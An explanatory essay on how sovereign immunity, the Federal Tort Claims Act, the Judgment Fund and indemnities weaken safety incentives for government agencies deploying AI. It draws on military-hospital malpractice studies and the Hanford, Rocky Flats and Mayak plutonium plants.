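# Safety Incentives for Government AI Under Sovereign Immunity

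## How governments avoid lawsuits and insurance premiums

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a state in its own courts unless the state consents. Most states have consented in part. In 1946 the United States consented to suits for ordinary negligence by federal employees, with exceptions that cover most policy choices, wartime combat, injuries abroad and nearly all harm to its own service members. This matters for artificial intelligence because government agencies use AI to sort benefit claims, read medical scans and guide weapons. An agency that deploys a faulty system can expect far less litigation than a private hospital would, and far fewer questions from an insurer before deployment.

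Tort liability is the duty to pay damages for wrongfully harming someone, apart from any duty under a contract. Contino and Kuersten (2023) write in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a legal overview for the US Congress, that it has at least two functions, which are to compensate injured people and to deter others from injuring them. Immunity weakens both functions, but accidents become more likely because deterrence is weaker.

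### The price of carelessness

Suppose that the user of a risky system spends an amount x on care, which might mean tests, training, monitoring or a slower rollout. Let p(x) be the chance of harm, which falls as x rises, H the size of the harm in dollars, and s the share of that harm that the user ends up paying. A user who looks only to their own costs picks the x that minimises

x + s·p(x)·H

Society bears the entire harm, so the right level of care is the one a user with s = 1 would choose. That user keeps spending until the last dollar of care saves one dollar of expected harm. A user with a smaller s stops sooner, and at s = 0 the cheapest choice is to spend nothing on care.

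Suppose an agency can buy a $2 million test before it fields a new system. The test cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%, which reduces expected harm by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million. A firm that would have to pay for the whole accident would buy the test. An agency that bears a tenth of the harm would gain only $0.4 million from the reduction, so it would skip the test. The agency would have to bear at least half the harm to recover the test's cost.

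The value of s is the product of three factors: the chance that a victim can sue and win, the fraction of the harm covered by damages, and the fraction of those damages paid from the budget of whoever chose x. If any factor is zero, s is zero.

Insurance can lead a firm to the same decision. A premium is roughly p(x)·H plus the insurer's costs and profit, and the firm pays it every year whether or not anything goes wrong. An insurer that could observe the test in the example could afford to charge a firm that runs it up to $4 million less. The firm then sees the benefit of care in this year's accounts, even though it will probably never be sued.

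Liability is also a weaker incentive for private firms when harms are very large, because they cannot pay the full cost. A company with $10 million in assets cannot pay for a $100 million accident, so its s is also about a tenth. The US government could pay virtually any judgment, but the law lowers its s.

### What the Federal Tort Claims Act allows

Before 1946, a person injured by a federal employee could sue the employee, who often had no money, or ask Congress for a private bill, a law granting relief to a particular claimant. According to *Immunity for “Discretionary” Functions* (Bruno, 2012), claimants were making as many as 2,300 such requests per Congress just before the law changed. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) replaced this system with a general waiver of immunity, a law by which a state consents to lawsuits over certain harms. The Act made the United States liable for its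 employees' torts "to the same extent as a private individual".

When a government employee negligently causes harm on the job, the government now replaces the employee as defendant and cannot make the employee repay the damages. If an exception defeats the claim against the government, the victim cannot sue the employee instead. An official who approves an untested system therefore faces no personal liability for ordinary negligence.

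The Act lists more than a dozen exceptions. The most important for technology is the discretionary function exception, which bars suits over choices involving policy judgment. The Supreme Court set out a two-step test for it in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and made the test easier for the government to pass in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991).

A judge first asks whether the employee had a choice. The employee had none if a federal statute, regulation or policy "specifically prescribes a course of action". The plaintiff in *Berkovitz* had allegedly caught polio from a vaccine, and alleged that the government had licensed the maker without first receiving required test data. No official had discretion to do that, so the exception did not bar the suit. Contino and Kuersten contrast it with *Rich v. United States* (2015), in which the government was immune from suit after members of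 a prison gang stabbed an inmate whom the Bureau of Prisons had not housed apart from them. Federal rules gave officials factors to weigh in deciding whether to separate prisoners, but did not require them to do so.

If the employee did have a choice, the judge asks whether policy considerations could have influenced it. Since *Gaubert*, courts presume that they did wherever the rules grant discretion. The exception can apply even if the official was negligent and never thought about policy, as long as the decision was "susceptible to policy analysis". The government has used the exception to defeat claims over exposure to radiation, asbestos, Agent Orange and HIV. Bruno adds the example of a postal official's decision about where to put a mailbox. He also cites legal scholar Stephen Nelson's count of reported cases, in which the government's success rate with the exception rose from about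 70% before *Gaubert* to about 76% after it. Reported cases are not a random sample, since the government may settle strong claims before a judge writes an opinion, but the figure suggests that plaintiffs have great difficulty overcoming the exception.

The exception does not cover plain carelessness, which involves no balancing of public interests. Examples include an inspector who takes a smoke break instead of checking a machine, and naval base staff who let toxic mould grow on the food in the commissary.

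An agency buying an AI system must decide which model to buy, how many errors to tolerate, how long to run trials, and whether a person reviews each output. These choices trade safety against money, speed or staff, and courts treat that kind of balancing as policy judgment. Unless a rule dictates the choice, someone harmed by the system will usually lose before any court considers whether the choice was a bad one. The plaintiff is in a stronger position if a binding rule requires a system to pass a particular test before use and an office uses one that has not passed. The case then resembles *Berkovitz*, which concerned a vaccine. If the rule only advises offices to consider testing where appropriate, the case is closer to *Rich*, and a few mandatory sentences in an otherwise advisory document will not necessarily save the claim.

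An agency that writes a strict safety rule makes itself easier to sue, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "should" to "shall". It is hard to know how often this motive softens a rule, because agencies have many other reasons to keep their rules flexible.

### The armed forces

Military users have further protection. The combatant activities exception bars suits arising from the military's wartime combat activities, and courts can interpret it broadly. In *Clark v. United States* (1996), a sergeant blamed his child's birth defects on toxins he was exposed to in Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War and on medications and shots from the Army. The court held that these were wartime activities.

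The foreign-country exception bars claims for injuries suffered abroad, even if the careless act took place in the United States. Air Force officials in California approved a family's move to a base in Spain with substandard medical facilities. The mother gave birth prematurely there, and the daughter suffered an injury that led to cerebral palsy. In 2017, a federal appeals court held that the claim arose in Spain and dismissed it. By the same logic, the family of a bystander killed overseas by an AI-guided weapon would have no claim under the Act, even if the fatal mistake was a testing decision made in Virginia.

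Under the Feres doctrine, service members cannot sue the government for injuries incident to their service. The doctrine is not in the Act's text. The Supreme Court created it in *Feres v. United States* (1950), when it dismissed three claims together. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, another had died after allegedly negligent treatment by army surgeons, and a third claimed that a surgeon had left a towel in his stomach. The Court's reasons, then and later, were that such suits would disrupt military discipline and that service members already receive benefits for injuries. Judges have criticised the doctrine for decades. Congress made an exception in 2022 for people exposed to the water at Camp Lejeune, the Marine Corps base, but the general rule stands. It has let economists compare the care of military patients who can sue with the care of those who cannot. It also prevents soldiers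 who train beside an autonomous vehicle from suing the government if the vehicle hits them, although they are among the people it is most likely to hit.

### North Dakota v. United States

A large claim against the government can depend on a single mandatory procedure, as a dispute over a protest camp shows. In 2016 thousands of opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline camped on North Dakota land managed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. Corps rules require a special use permit for such a gathering, with conditions on insurance, structures and waste. The protesters never formally applied for one, but the Corps announced in a press release that it had granted a permit. In 2019 the state sued the federal government for roughly $38 million in emergency costs.

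The government pleaded the discretionary function exception and lost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024), the trial judge found that the Corps's failure to follow its own permit process "tainted all other decisions", so the exception did not protect choices about handling the crowd that might otherwise have looked like policy. After a four-week trial, the U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota awarded $27.85 million. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Judgment* (2025), the court held that the United States "had a mandatory procedure, it did not follow that procedure", and that harm followed.

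The government appealed, then offered to settle if the judge would void the judgment and three other orders. The North Dakota Monitor reported from a hearing in May 2026 that a Justice Department lawyer described the consequences of leaving the rulings in place as "troublesome for the United States". The judge voided them that month. In June the state received the full sum it had won, as the Indigenous news outlet ICT reported in *Federal government to pay North Dakota $28M for Dakota Access Pipeline protests*. The Justice Department (2026) said it still disputed the court's reading of the FTCA. Politics may have made the deal easier, since the department blamed the Obama administration for the events in its statement. Still, the government gave up its appeal and paid the whole award to remove rulings that did not bind any other court.

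The Congressional Research Service has observed that when a statute leaves a decision to an agency but the agency's own regulation imposes a duty, the agency in effect waives an immunity that Congress may have meant to keep. Congress could amend the Act so that only statutes, not regulations, can make a function mandatory. Agencies could then write strict rules without fear of lawsuits, but the threat of a lawsuit would no longer deter them from breaking those rules.

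### Who pays when the government loses

Even when a plaintiff wins, the money seldom comes from the agency at fault. It usually comes from the Judgment Fund, a Treasury account that Congress created in 1956 to avoid voting on each award. Congress still had to vote on awards above $100,000 until 1977, when it removed the Fund's cap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements*. Without those votes, legislators had one less occasion to ask what had gone wrong.

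The Fund now has no limit, and in most cases the responsible agency does not have to pay it back, as the Treasury explains on the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Judgment Fund* page. Agencies must reimburse it in contract disputes and in cases under the No FEAR Act, which deals with discrimination and retaliation against federal employees, but Congress has not required the same for negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Judgment Fund* (2013), the Fund does not cover tort settlements below $2,500 or judgments against the Postal Service. An ordinary agency therefore pays for very small settlements but not for a $28 million judgment, so s in the formula stays close to zero even when victims win in full.

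Federal agencies do not normally buy insurance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, explained in decision B-244473.2 that the government's resources are so large that carrying its own risks costs less than paying premiums. A federal agency may not buy insurance against property loss or tort claims unless a statute authorises it, a policy restated in *District of Columbia- Purchase of Commercial Insurance Against Catastrophic Risks*. The policy is financially sound, because an insurer charges more than the expected loss and the Treasury can absorb the loss anyway. However, it also means that no underwriter examines an agency's AI before the agency switches it on. GAO has allowed exceptions where insurance brings services that the government could not otherwise get, and an insurer's safety inspections might conceivably qualify as such a service.

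### Claims that succeed, in America and elsewhere

Governments can still be sued. In fiscal 2022, the United States paid about $525 million under the FTCA, and plaintiffs filed some 3,000 new tort cases against it. The Treasury processed more than 9,000 Judgment Fund payments of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to *It's time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund's pockets*, by the watchdog group CREW. Typical claimants include victims of traffic accidents and veterans harmed by government medical staff. If a doctor at a veterans' hospital carelessly followed a wrong AI diagnosis, the hospital would probably face a claim of this kind, though government lawyers might argue that the claim actually challenges the choice of software.

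Other countries set different limits on government liability. Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 made the government liable for its servants' torts much as a private employer is. Like Feres, the Act barred service members from suing over service-related injuries, but Parliament lifted that bar in 1987. They can now sue over negligent equipment or training, subject to a judge-made immunity for combat. In France, administrative courts make the state pay for faults in public services and, for some dangerous activities, even without proof of fault. A founding case for this no-fault liability concerned an army munitions depot that exploded outside Paris during the First World War. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the FTCA does not allow liability without fault, even for ultrahazardous activities.

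In Germany, Article 34 of the constitution transfers an official's liability to the state. In a suit over an air strike that a German colonel ordered near Kunduz, Afghanistan, the Federal Court of Justice refused to apply that liability to combat abroad. Under China's State Compensation Law, the state owes payment for listed wrongful acts by administrative bodies, police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. A claimant normally has to apply first to the body that caused the harm.

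The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The Act does cover civilian public bodies, such as a welfare office that scores claimants. Private companies can face fines in every member state, but each state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies.

### Votes and money

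Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, doubts the formula's assumption that an agency which had to pay damages would take more care to avoid them. He writes about compensation for constitutional violations and for the taking of private property, but the reasoning also applies to accidents. A firm's owners lose money when it pays damages, but taxpayers fund the damages government pays, and officials suffer only if voters, or groups that matter to them, notice and object. Government responds to political incentives rather than market ones, so a rise in s need not change x. Compensation might even make a dangerous programme easier to run, by quieting the people with the most reason to complain.

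In *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007), Rosenthal argues that damages judgments give politicians a reason to prevent losses because they divert public money from purposes that win political support. As evidence, he notes that legislatures keep enacting immunity statutes, which they would have little reason to do if judgments did not harm them politically. He still finds the case for ordinary tort liability against governments weak, because voters already give officials some reason to invest in safety, jurors are badly placed to judge how a government should divide scarce funds, and the damages fall on taxpayers who did nothing wrong.

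The size of the government also matters. Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are risk-averse about paying compensation, and he therefore proposes reducing what they owe when they take property. Such risk aversion is plausible for a town that could have to raise taxes after one large judgment, but much less so for the US Treasury.

Rosenthal's mechanism works only if the person who chooses the level of care loses something when the government has to pay a judgment. A mayor with a single city budget may, but the manager of a federal AI programme does not, because the Judgment Fund pays. The North Dakota settlement is consistent with this difference. The department that defends the government in court cared a great deal about future lawsuits, while the Corps would not ordinarily have to repay an award of that kind. Levinson's description therefore suits federal agencies better than local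 governments, partly because Congress arranged for the Judgment Fund to pay on the agencies' behalf.

Political and career losses can still partly replace damages as an incentive for safety. Let C be the dollar value of the office, promotion or funding that decision-makers would lose after an accident. They then minimise x + p(x)·(s·H + C). With s at zero, the $2 million test is worth buying only if C is at least $50 million, since the test reduces the risk by four percentage points. C may reach that figure if the accident causes a scandal that ends careers and cancels a programme. It will not if nobody traces the harm back to the system, and it may not if the victims are foreigners or people with little political voice.

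That leaves six ways to improve safety. Binding rules, if enforced, prevent the agency from choosing x itself. Testing with ordinary users under realistic conditions gives an estimate of p(x) before an accident happens. Auditors, including inspectors general inside agencies and GAO outside them, can find neglected safeguards and report them to Congress. A technical authority, a person or office that can refuse to certify a system and does not answer to the programme's manager, can stop a launch that the manager wants. Duties on suppliers, whether through contracts or lawsuits, make companies pay for carelessness, since they have no sovereign immunity of their own. Political and career consequences raise C, especially when investigators can name the official who accepted the risk.

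## Military hospitals where some patients cannot sue

It is hard to test whether government users take less care when they bear less of the harm, because immunity usually bars claims by almost everyone an agency might injure. American military hospitals are an exception. Under the Feres doctrine, a soldier injured by a careless military doctor cannot sue, but a soldier's wife injured by the same mistake in the same ward can. In *Defensive Medicine*, the economists Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference to estimate how care changes when patients lose the right to sue. Defensive medicine is care that doctors give, or withhold, because they fear a lawsuit.

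### Two groups of patients, two kinds of hospital

The Military Health System spends about $50 billion a year on care for service members and their families. It treats some of them on base and pays civilian hospitals to treat others. The right to sue depends on both the patient and the place:

| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Service members on active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
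| Family members | Can sue | Can sue |

A comparison of soldiers with their relatives would be misleading, because soldiers are healthier than most people. So would a comparison of soldiers on base with soldiers off base, because military hospitals may work differently whoever the patient is. Frakes and Gruber therefore combined the two:

effect of immunity = (service members on base − service members off base) − (family members on base − family members off base)

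The second bracket measures how care in military hospitals differs from care off base for patients who can sue in either place. Subtracting it from the first leaves the difference that appears only when patients lose the right to sue. In one version of the analysis, which covers all ages, care was about 5% less intensive on base than off for family members, and about 9% less intensive for service members. Immunity would account for the gap of about 4 percentage points.

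The data came from the records of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Frakes and Gruber studied hospital stays because inpatient care carries more legal risk than a clinic visit and its results are easier to observe. They measured the intensity of about 2.45 million stays, scoring each by the resources it used.

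The subtraction fails if the sickest soldiers tend to go to one kind of hospital and the sickest relatives do not. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the closure of 15 military hospitals, most of them under a national programme of base closures, because a closure pushes nearby patients towards civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. For people who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital, a closure cut the chance of treatment in any military hospital by 23%. Frakes and Gruber show in their appendix that care for service members in the affected areas then became 3% to 4% more intensive relative to care for families in the same areas. Dropping any one base from the data did not change the result.

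That rise is large given how few admissions moved off base. Only about 13 in every 100 service members' admissions did, so a 5% effect on those alone would have raised the average by less than 1%. Either liability mattered more for the patients who moved, or the closures changed something besides the right to sue.

### Fewer tests, no measurable harm

Frakes and Gruber's main estimate is that immunity reduced inpatient spending by 5%, which they call "suggestive evidence". Immunity is associated with less intensive care in every version of the analysis, but the size of the effect varies with the method. For urgent conditions, where patients have little choice about when to seek care, the estimates range from about 2% to 4%. They range from 10% to 13% when the sample includes children and people over 60 and the analysis relies on distance and closures.

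Doctors cut back mostly on diagnosis. Patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing, which included X-rays, scans, electrocardiograms and endoscopies. The effect was stronger in states that do not cap damages for pain and suffering, according to the trade publication RevCycleIntelligence's report on the working paper. This would be expected if fear of lawsuits was the cause, because off-base doctors in those states risk larger damages.

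Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that patients without the right to sue had worse outcomes, though NBER's summary calls the results on outcomes "not dispositive". Across all the admissions they studied, 0.47% of patients died within 90 days and 0.84% within a year, 4.01% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, and 1.54% had a recorded safety incident.

On its face, this suggests that the threat of lawsuits led doctors to order tests that did little for patients. One reason to expect such waste in medicine is that doctors don't pay for the scans they order, whereas the formula assumes that the user pays for precautions. Doctors may still fear the consequences of a missed diagnosis, so the threat of lawsuits can push testing past the point where it is worth its cost. An agency that tests an AI system pays from its own budget and delays its own project. This gives it a strong incentive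 to test too little, so removing the threat of lawsuits is less likely to reduce waste.

### Childbirth

In a follow-up, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) applied the same comparison to births. Many mothers in the records gave birth more than once, so the economists could also compare deliveries by the same woman under different liability rules. Obstetrics is a natural place to look for defensive medicine because earlier research projected that 74% of obstetricians and gynaecologists would face a malpractice claim by age 45, compared with 55% of doctors in internal medicine.

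Immunity had the opposite effect here, raising the rate of caesarean deliveries by about 4% and making treatment slightly more intensive overall. MIT News reported Gruber's explanation that doctors who worry about "errors of commission" may do less. A surgeon who operates and injures the mother has made an obvious mistake, so the threat of a lawsuit can make doctors more likely to wait. Frakes and Gruber again found no change in outcomes, but they stress that some of these estimates are imprecise.

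The studies all find that doctors respond to liability, but they differ on whether it leads them to do more or less. Liability seems to push doctors towards whichever choice is easier to defend afterwards, which is often an extra test in general medicine and may be intervening less in a delivery room. Similarly, the threat of lawsuits could lead an agency to check an AI system more thoroughly, or to avoid using one that would have helped people.

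### What the comparison could miss

The same doctors treat soldiers, who cannot sue, and other patients who can. A doctor who learns to order a scan for every head injury may do so without checking whether the patient is a soldier, and comparing the two groups would then understate the effect of liability. Doctors who treat many soldiers may also become less cautious with all their patients. In the simplest comparisons, family members did receive 3% to 5% less intensive care on base than off. But military doctors are also more likely to be on salary, which gives them less reason to order extra procedures. The gap also disappeared or reversed when Frakes and Gruber adjusted for how far patients lived from a military hospital.

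Rare errors are a bigger problem. If immunity had raised 90-day deaths by 5%, one more patient would have died for roughly every 4,300 admissions. A four-way comparison of 2.45 million admissions could easily fail to detect that increase, even though it would mean more than a hundred extra deaths across half a million admissions. The outcome measures also don't capture later harm, such as a death three years on from a tumour that a skipped scan would have caught. Young, fit patients also survive mistakes that would kill older ones.

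The military's internal reports were a poor substitute for lawsuits. *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) says GAO found that a fragmented system for tracking serious medical events had led to missing, incomplete and duplicate reports. In 2021, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Defense Health Agency still had different reporting procedures.

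*In defense of direct care* (2022) simulated reduced access to military hospitals and predicted consistently worse results for patients, even if only the hospitals with the worst safety records closed. Immunity therefore does not seem to have made military hospitals worse overall than the civilian alternatives. However, the simulations do not isolate the effect of immunity, and even a good hospital might be better if all its patients could sue.

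### What kept the doctors careful

Immunity removed the threat of a lawsuit but left almost every other safeguard in place. Military doctors still had licences to protect, colleagues who reviewed their work, and training in a profession with shared ideas about good care. Those ideas had developed largely in civilian hospitals, where patients can sue. The study therefore measures what happens when some of a hospital's patients lose one of several safeguards.

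Even the patients who could sue posed little financial threat to a military doctor, since the Judgment Fund usually pays, but they posed a more serious threat to the doctor's career. ACEP Now's *Understanding Medical Liability In Military Medicine*, written for emergency physicians, explains that if a review committee finds negligence and the government pays any amount, the doctor's name goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals consult when hiring. In the formula, s was close to zero for every patient on base, and the right to sue worked mainly by raising C, the personal harm an accident causes the person who made the decision.

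Some of these conditions hold when a government hospital uses AI. A radiologist who reads scans with a model's help still has a licence and faces peer review. The hospital also records deaths and readmissions, so it may notice if the model makes care worse. Staff are on salary, as they would be at almost any agency.

Most of the conditions are absent when a welfare office uses a model to flag suspected fraud or an army uses one to pick targets. No licensing board can strike off the manager who chose the model or set its error threshold. Engineers have professional habits but no settled standard of care for AI comparable to a doctor's, and no register follows them from job to job. The harm is also harder to see, because a family that wrongly loses a benefit may simply give up, and survivors of a mistaken strike may never learn that software was involved. A flaw in a model can also affect every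 case it handles, rather than the one patient affected by a doctor's skipped test.

The finding on diagnostic tests is the most likely to carry over to AI. When the threat of a lawsuit disappeared, doctors cut back most on looking for problems they had not yet found. The equivalent for AI is testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Hospitals could do somewhat less testing without measurable harm because they were already doing a great deal, but an agency that starts with little testing has no room to cut back safely.

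### Claims without courts

Congress has since given service members a partial substitute for lawsuits. A provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 lets them or their families claim compensation for malpractice in military hospitals. The provision resulted from a campaign by Master Sergeant Richard Stayskal, an Army Green Beret who believed that military doctors had missed several chances to catch his lung cancer.

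The military service that provided the care decides the claim. Its lawyers review the records and any expert opinions. A claimant who loses can usually appeal to a board run by the Defense Health Agency. The Defense Department's *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026) explains that the board's decision is final and that no court can review it. Several exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act also apply to these claims, including those for discretionary functions and combatant activities. Claimants who lose receive the expert reports behind the decision, but not the hospital's internal quality reviews.

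Many claims fail for procedural reasons. The department resolved 80 claims in fiscal 2024 and offered settlements in 12. It rejected 25 on the merits, because the doctors had met the standard of care or had not caused the injury. Another 27 failed because the claimant did not fix an incomplete filing, for example by adding an expert report, and 11 failed because they were filed too late.

By June 2024, the services had received 597 claims and approved only 20, according to *Military Services Approving Roughly 3% of Malpractice Claims from Service Members* (2024). By May 2026, they had received 764 and approved 73, as Nieberg (2026) reported in *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims since 2020*. The Army had approved 45 of these, and the Navy and Air Force 14 each. The services had denied 398 claims, including Stayskal's, and were still reviewing 293, so they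 had approved about 15% of the claims they had decided.

The services had paid out about $15 million, although Congress set aside $400 million for the first decade. The payments come to roughly $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005% of the health system's $50 billion in spending, which is far too little to change how the system operates. A low approval rate does not by itself show that the reviewers are unfair, since many patients with bad outcomes received competent care.

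Individual awards are also limited. The department raised its cap on damages for pain and suffering and similar losses from $600,000 to $750,000 in 2023, and it stopped subtracting other government benefits from those damages in 2024. It still subtracts them from damages for financial losses. In 2019 a doctor at Fort Bragg cut an artery while performing a caesarean on Lauren Palladini, a 22-year-old Army specialist, who eventually needed a hysterectomy. She filed a claim in 2020 and won in April 2026, when officials acknowledged that her doctors had "breached the standard of care". But the Defense Health Agency would not pay for a surrogate because it ruled that her other benefits "fully offset" her medical expenses. Palladini says that most of her disability pay is for unrelated injuries from her time in an airborne unit.

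Reformers have focused on who decides malpractice claims. Bloomberg Government's *Soldier Who Led Military Malpractice Fight Gets Claim Denied* reported that after Stayskal's claim was denied, one lawmaker considered having a third party review rejected claims or having each service judge another's cases. Other members of Congress have proposed letting federal district courts decide. Under any of these changes, the organisation whose doctors are accused of a mistake would no longer make the final decision on whether they made one.

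## Plutonium plants in the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union both let the organisations that made plutonium for nuclear weapons regulate themselves, and neither government had much to fear from lawsuits. Military doctors could take their standards of care from civilian hospitals, but early plutonium plants had no civilian equivalent to learn from, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking them. Plutonium production contaminated the surrounding area in both countries, though people near the Soviet plant received much larger doses of radiation.

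### Hanford, Rocky Flats and Mayak

The US government built Hanford, in Washington state, during the Second World War, and the site made about two-thirds of the plutonium for the American arsenal. Workers extracted the plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131. The iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink it, especially children. Half of it decays every eight days, so an operator can avoid most of the release by letting the fuel cool for a few months before dissolving it. Wartime managers were in too much of a hurry to wait that long. Hanford released about 730,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957, most of it in 1945. By comparison, the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 released fewer than 30 curies.

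In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment called the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air, so operators dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. Nobody warned the people downwind, who learned of the experiment in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old records. The Green Run accounted for only about 1% of Hanford's iodine emissions. Routine production released far more, but those emissions had fallen steeply by 1948 without any lawsuit, because the site's own radiation specialists pressed managers to let fuel cool for longer.

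Researchers later examined 3,440 people born near Hanford between 1940 and 1946. Their thyroids had absorbed an average of 174 milligrays, and the highest dose was almost 3,000. A gray measures the radiation energy that tissue absorbs. People with higher doses did not have more thyroid disease. But the researchers had to estimate doses partly from what families remembered about the milk they drank fifty years earlier, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A court would have had the same difficulty deciding whose illness Hanford had caused.

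Rocky Flats, outside Denver, opened in 1952 to shape plutonium into the cores of bombs. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969. Drums of contaminated oil also leaked onto open ground for years, and wind carried some of the plutonium off the site. Residents learned of this only after independent scientists tested the soil following the 1969 fire.

The Soviet counterpart was Mayak, in the southern Urals, which started work in 1948. Between 1949 and 1956 it discharged about 2.75 million curies of waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. About 28,000 people lived along the banks, and the authorities eventually moved some 7,500 of them. In a long-running study of about 30,000 residents, the average dose to the bone marrow was several hundred milligrays, and researchers attribute about half of the leukaemia deaths to radiation. Mayak's workers fared worse still. In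 1949 those at the plant that extracted the plutonium received about 1 sievert on average, 20 times the current US annual limit for radiation workers. (A sievert is a gray adjusted for biological harm.)

On 29 September 1957 a Mayak tank holding at least 70 tonnes of liquid waste exploded after its cooling failed and the waste dried out. The accident, named after the nearby town of Kyshtym, released about 20 million curies. Most of this fell on or near the site, but about 2 million curies drifted over an area with some 270,000 inhabitants. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people, most of them months later. The first 1,100 or so left within about ten days, after an average dose of roughly 500 millisieverts. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

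Immunity from lawsuits cannot explain why Mayak was so much worse, since people near the American plants could not realistically sue either, because they did not know what they had breathed. Hanford had more money, a much larger river to dilute its waste, and safety staff whom managers sometimes heeded. Mayak's managers answered to Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, and had reason to fear for their lives if the plutonium came late. They stood to lose far more from a delay than from an accident, so their fear made the plant more dangerous.

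### One agency, indemnified contractors

From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission both made America's nuclear weapons and regulated nuclear safety. Congress split it in 1974 and gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, but the weapons plants stayed with an agency that oversaw itself. That agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded the plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise production. The law still describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these sites, as quoted in an Energy Department official's slide presentation (Sosson, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026).

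Private companies ran the plants under contract. DuPont and then General Electric operated Hanford, while Dow Chemical and then Rockwell operated Rocky Flats. People could sue these companies, but each had an indemnity, a promise by the government to cover its liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 wrote this promise into law, and in 1988 Congress required the Department of Energy to indemnify its nuclear contractors. The indemnity applies even when a contractor has been grossly negligent. A contractor could therefore lose a lawsuit over a nuclear accident without paying the damages, so its s was close to zero. The same would be true of an AI supplier with a full government indemnity.

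Thousands of people who had lived downwind of Hanford sued its former contractors, starting in 1990. A federal appeals court held that the companies were liable even without proof of negligence, a form of liability the Federal Tort Claims Act would not have allowed in a suit against the government itself. Plaintiffs still had to prove that Hanford had caused their illnesses, and the last cases settled only in 2015. Landowners near Rocky Flats also sued in 1990. In 2016 Dow and Rockwell's successor agreed to pay them $375 million, and the federal government covered the cost.

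Without this kind of indemnity, few companies would risk a nuclear accident for an ordinary fee. In 1988 Congress tried to restore some of the lost incentive by letting the department fine contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules. Non-profit contractors, including the university that ran the Los Alamos laboratory, did not have to pay such fines until Congress changed the law in 2005.

### The raid on Rocky Flats

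On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided Rocky Flats, a bomb factory that belonged to another part of the federal government. They got through the gates by arranging a meeting with the plant's managers about a supposed threat from environmental extremists.

Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes, including illegal storage of hazardous waste, and paid an $18.5 million fine. This was a record for hazardous-waste crimes, but it was less than the performance bonuses Rockwell had collected for running the plant. Members of the grand jury wanted to charge individuals, including Energy Department employees. Prosecutors refused, partly because they thought the department's culture had encouraged the violations.

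The raid harmed the weapons programme more than it harmed Rockwell's finances. Rocky Flats stopped making bomb cores that year and never resumed, and the United States did not produce another core for its arsenal until 2007. Three weeks after the raid, the energy secretary, James Watkins, announced that at least 51% of a contractor's performance bonus would depend on its environmental, safety and health performance. Contractors had previously earned much of that money by meeting production targets, so the change probably gave their managers a more immediate reason to be careful than the remote chance of another prosecution did.

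### Fines against the government

States also wanted to punish the department directly. Ohio sued over Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati, and sought fines for violations of hazardous-waste and clean-water laws. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from fines for past violations. A state could seek penalties only to make an agency obey a court order, so an agency faced no fines under these laws for violations it committed before a court ordered it to stop.

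Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which waived federal immunity from fines under hazardous-waste law and required the Energy Department to plan how it would treat its radioactive hazardous waste. The Act did not extend the waiver to the Clean Water Act, and it protected individual federal employees from civil fines. Still, it gave the states leverage, because an agency normally pays a regulator's fine from its own budget, whereas the Judgment Fund pays most court awards.

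New Mexico used this power after a drum of waste burst in an underground repository in 2014 and contaminated about 20 workers. The state proposed penalties of $54 million. The department settled for $74 million, mostly in spending on local projects, including repairs to roads used to truck its waste. A settlement like that still costs an agency money, but less than the full amount if the agency benefits from the projects.

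Fines may also influence public bodies less than they influence companies. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that public managers find it harder than companies do to comply with a rule, and easier to break it. A public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for new equipment, while a company can often pass the cost on to customers. A public agency that breaks the rules will rarely lose business to a competitor, and it may have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when environmental law blocked one of its dams, then won an exemption from Congress. Regulators may also hold back because a fine on an agency falls on the public they serve, and they cannot threaten to close an agency such as the US Navy.

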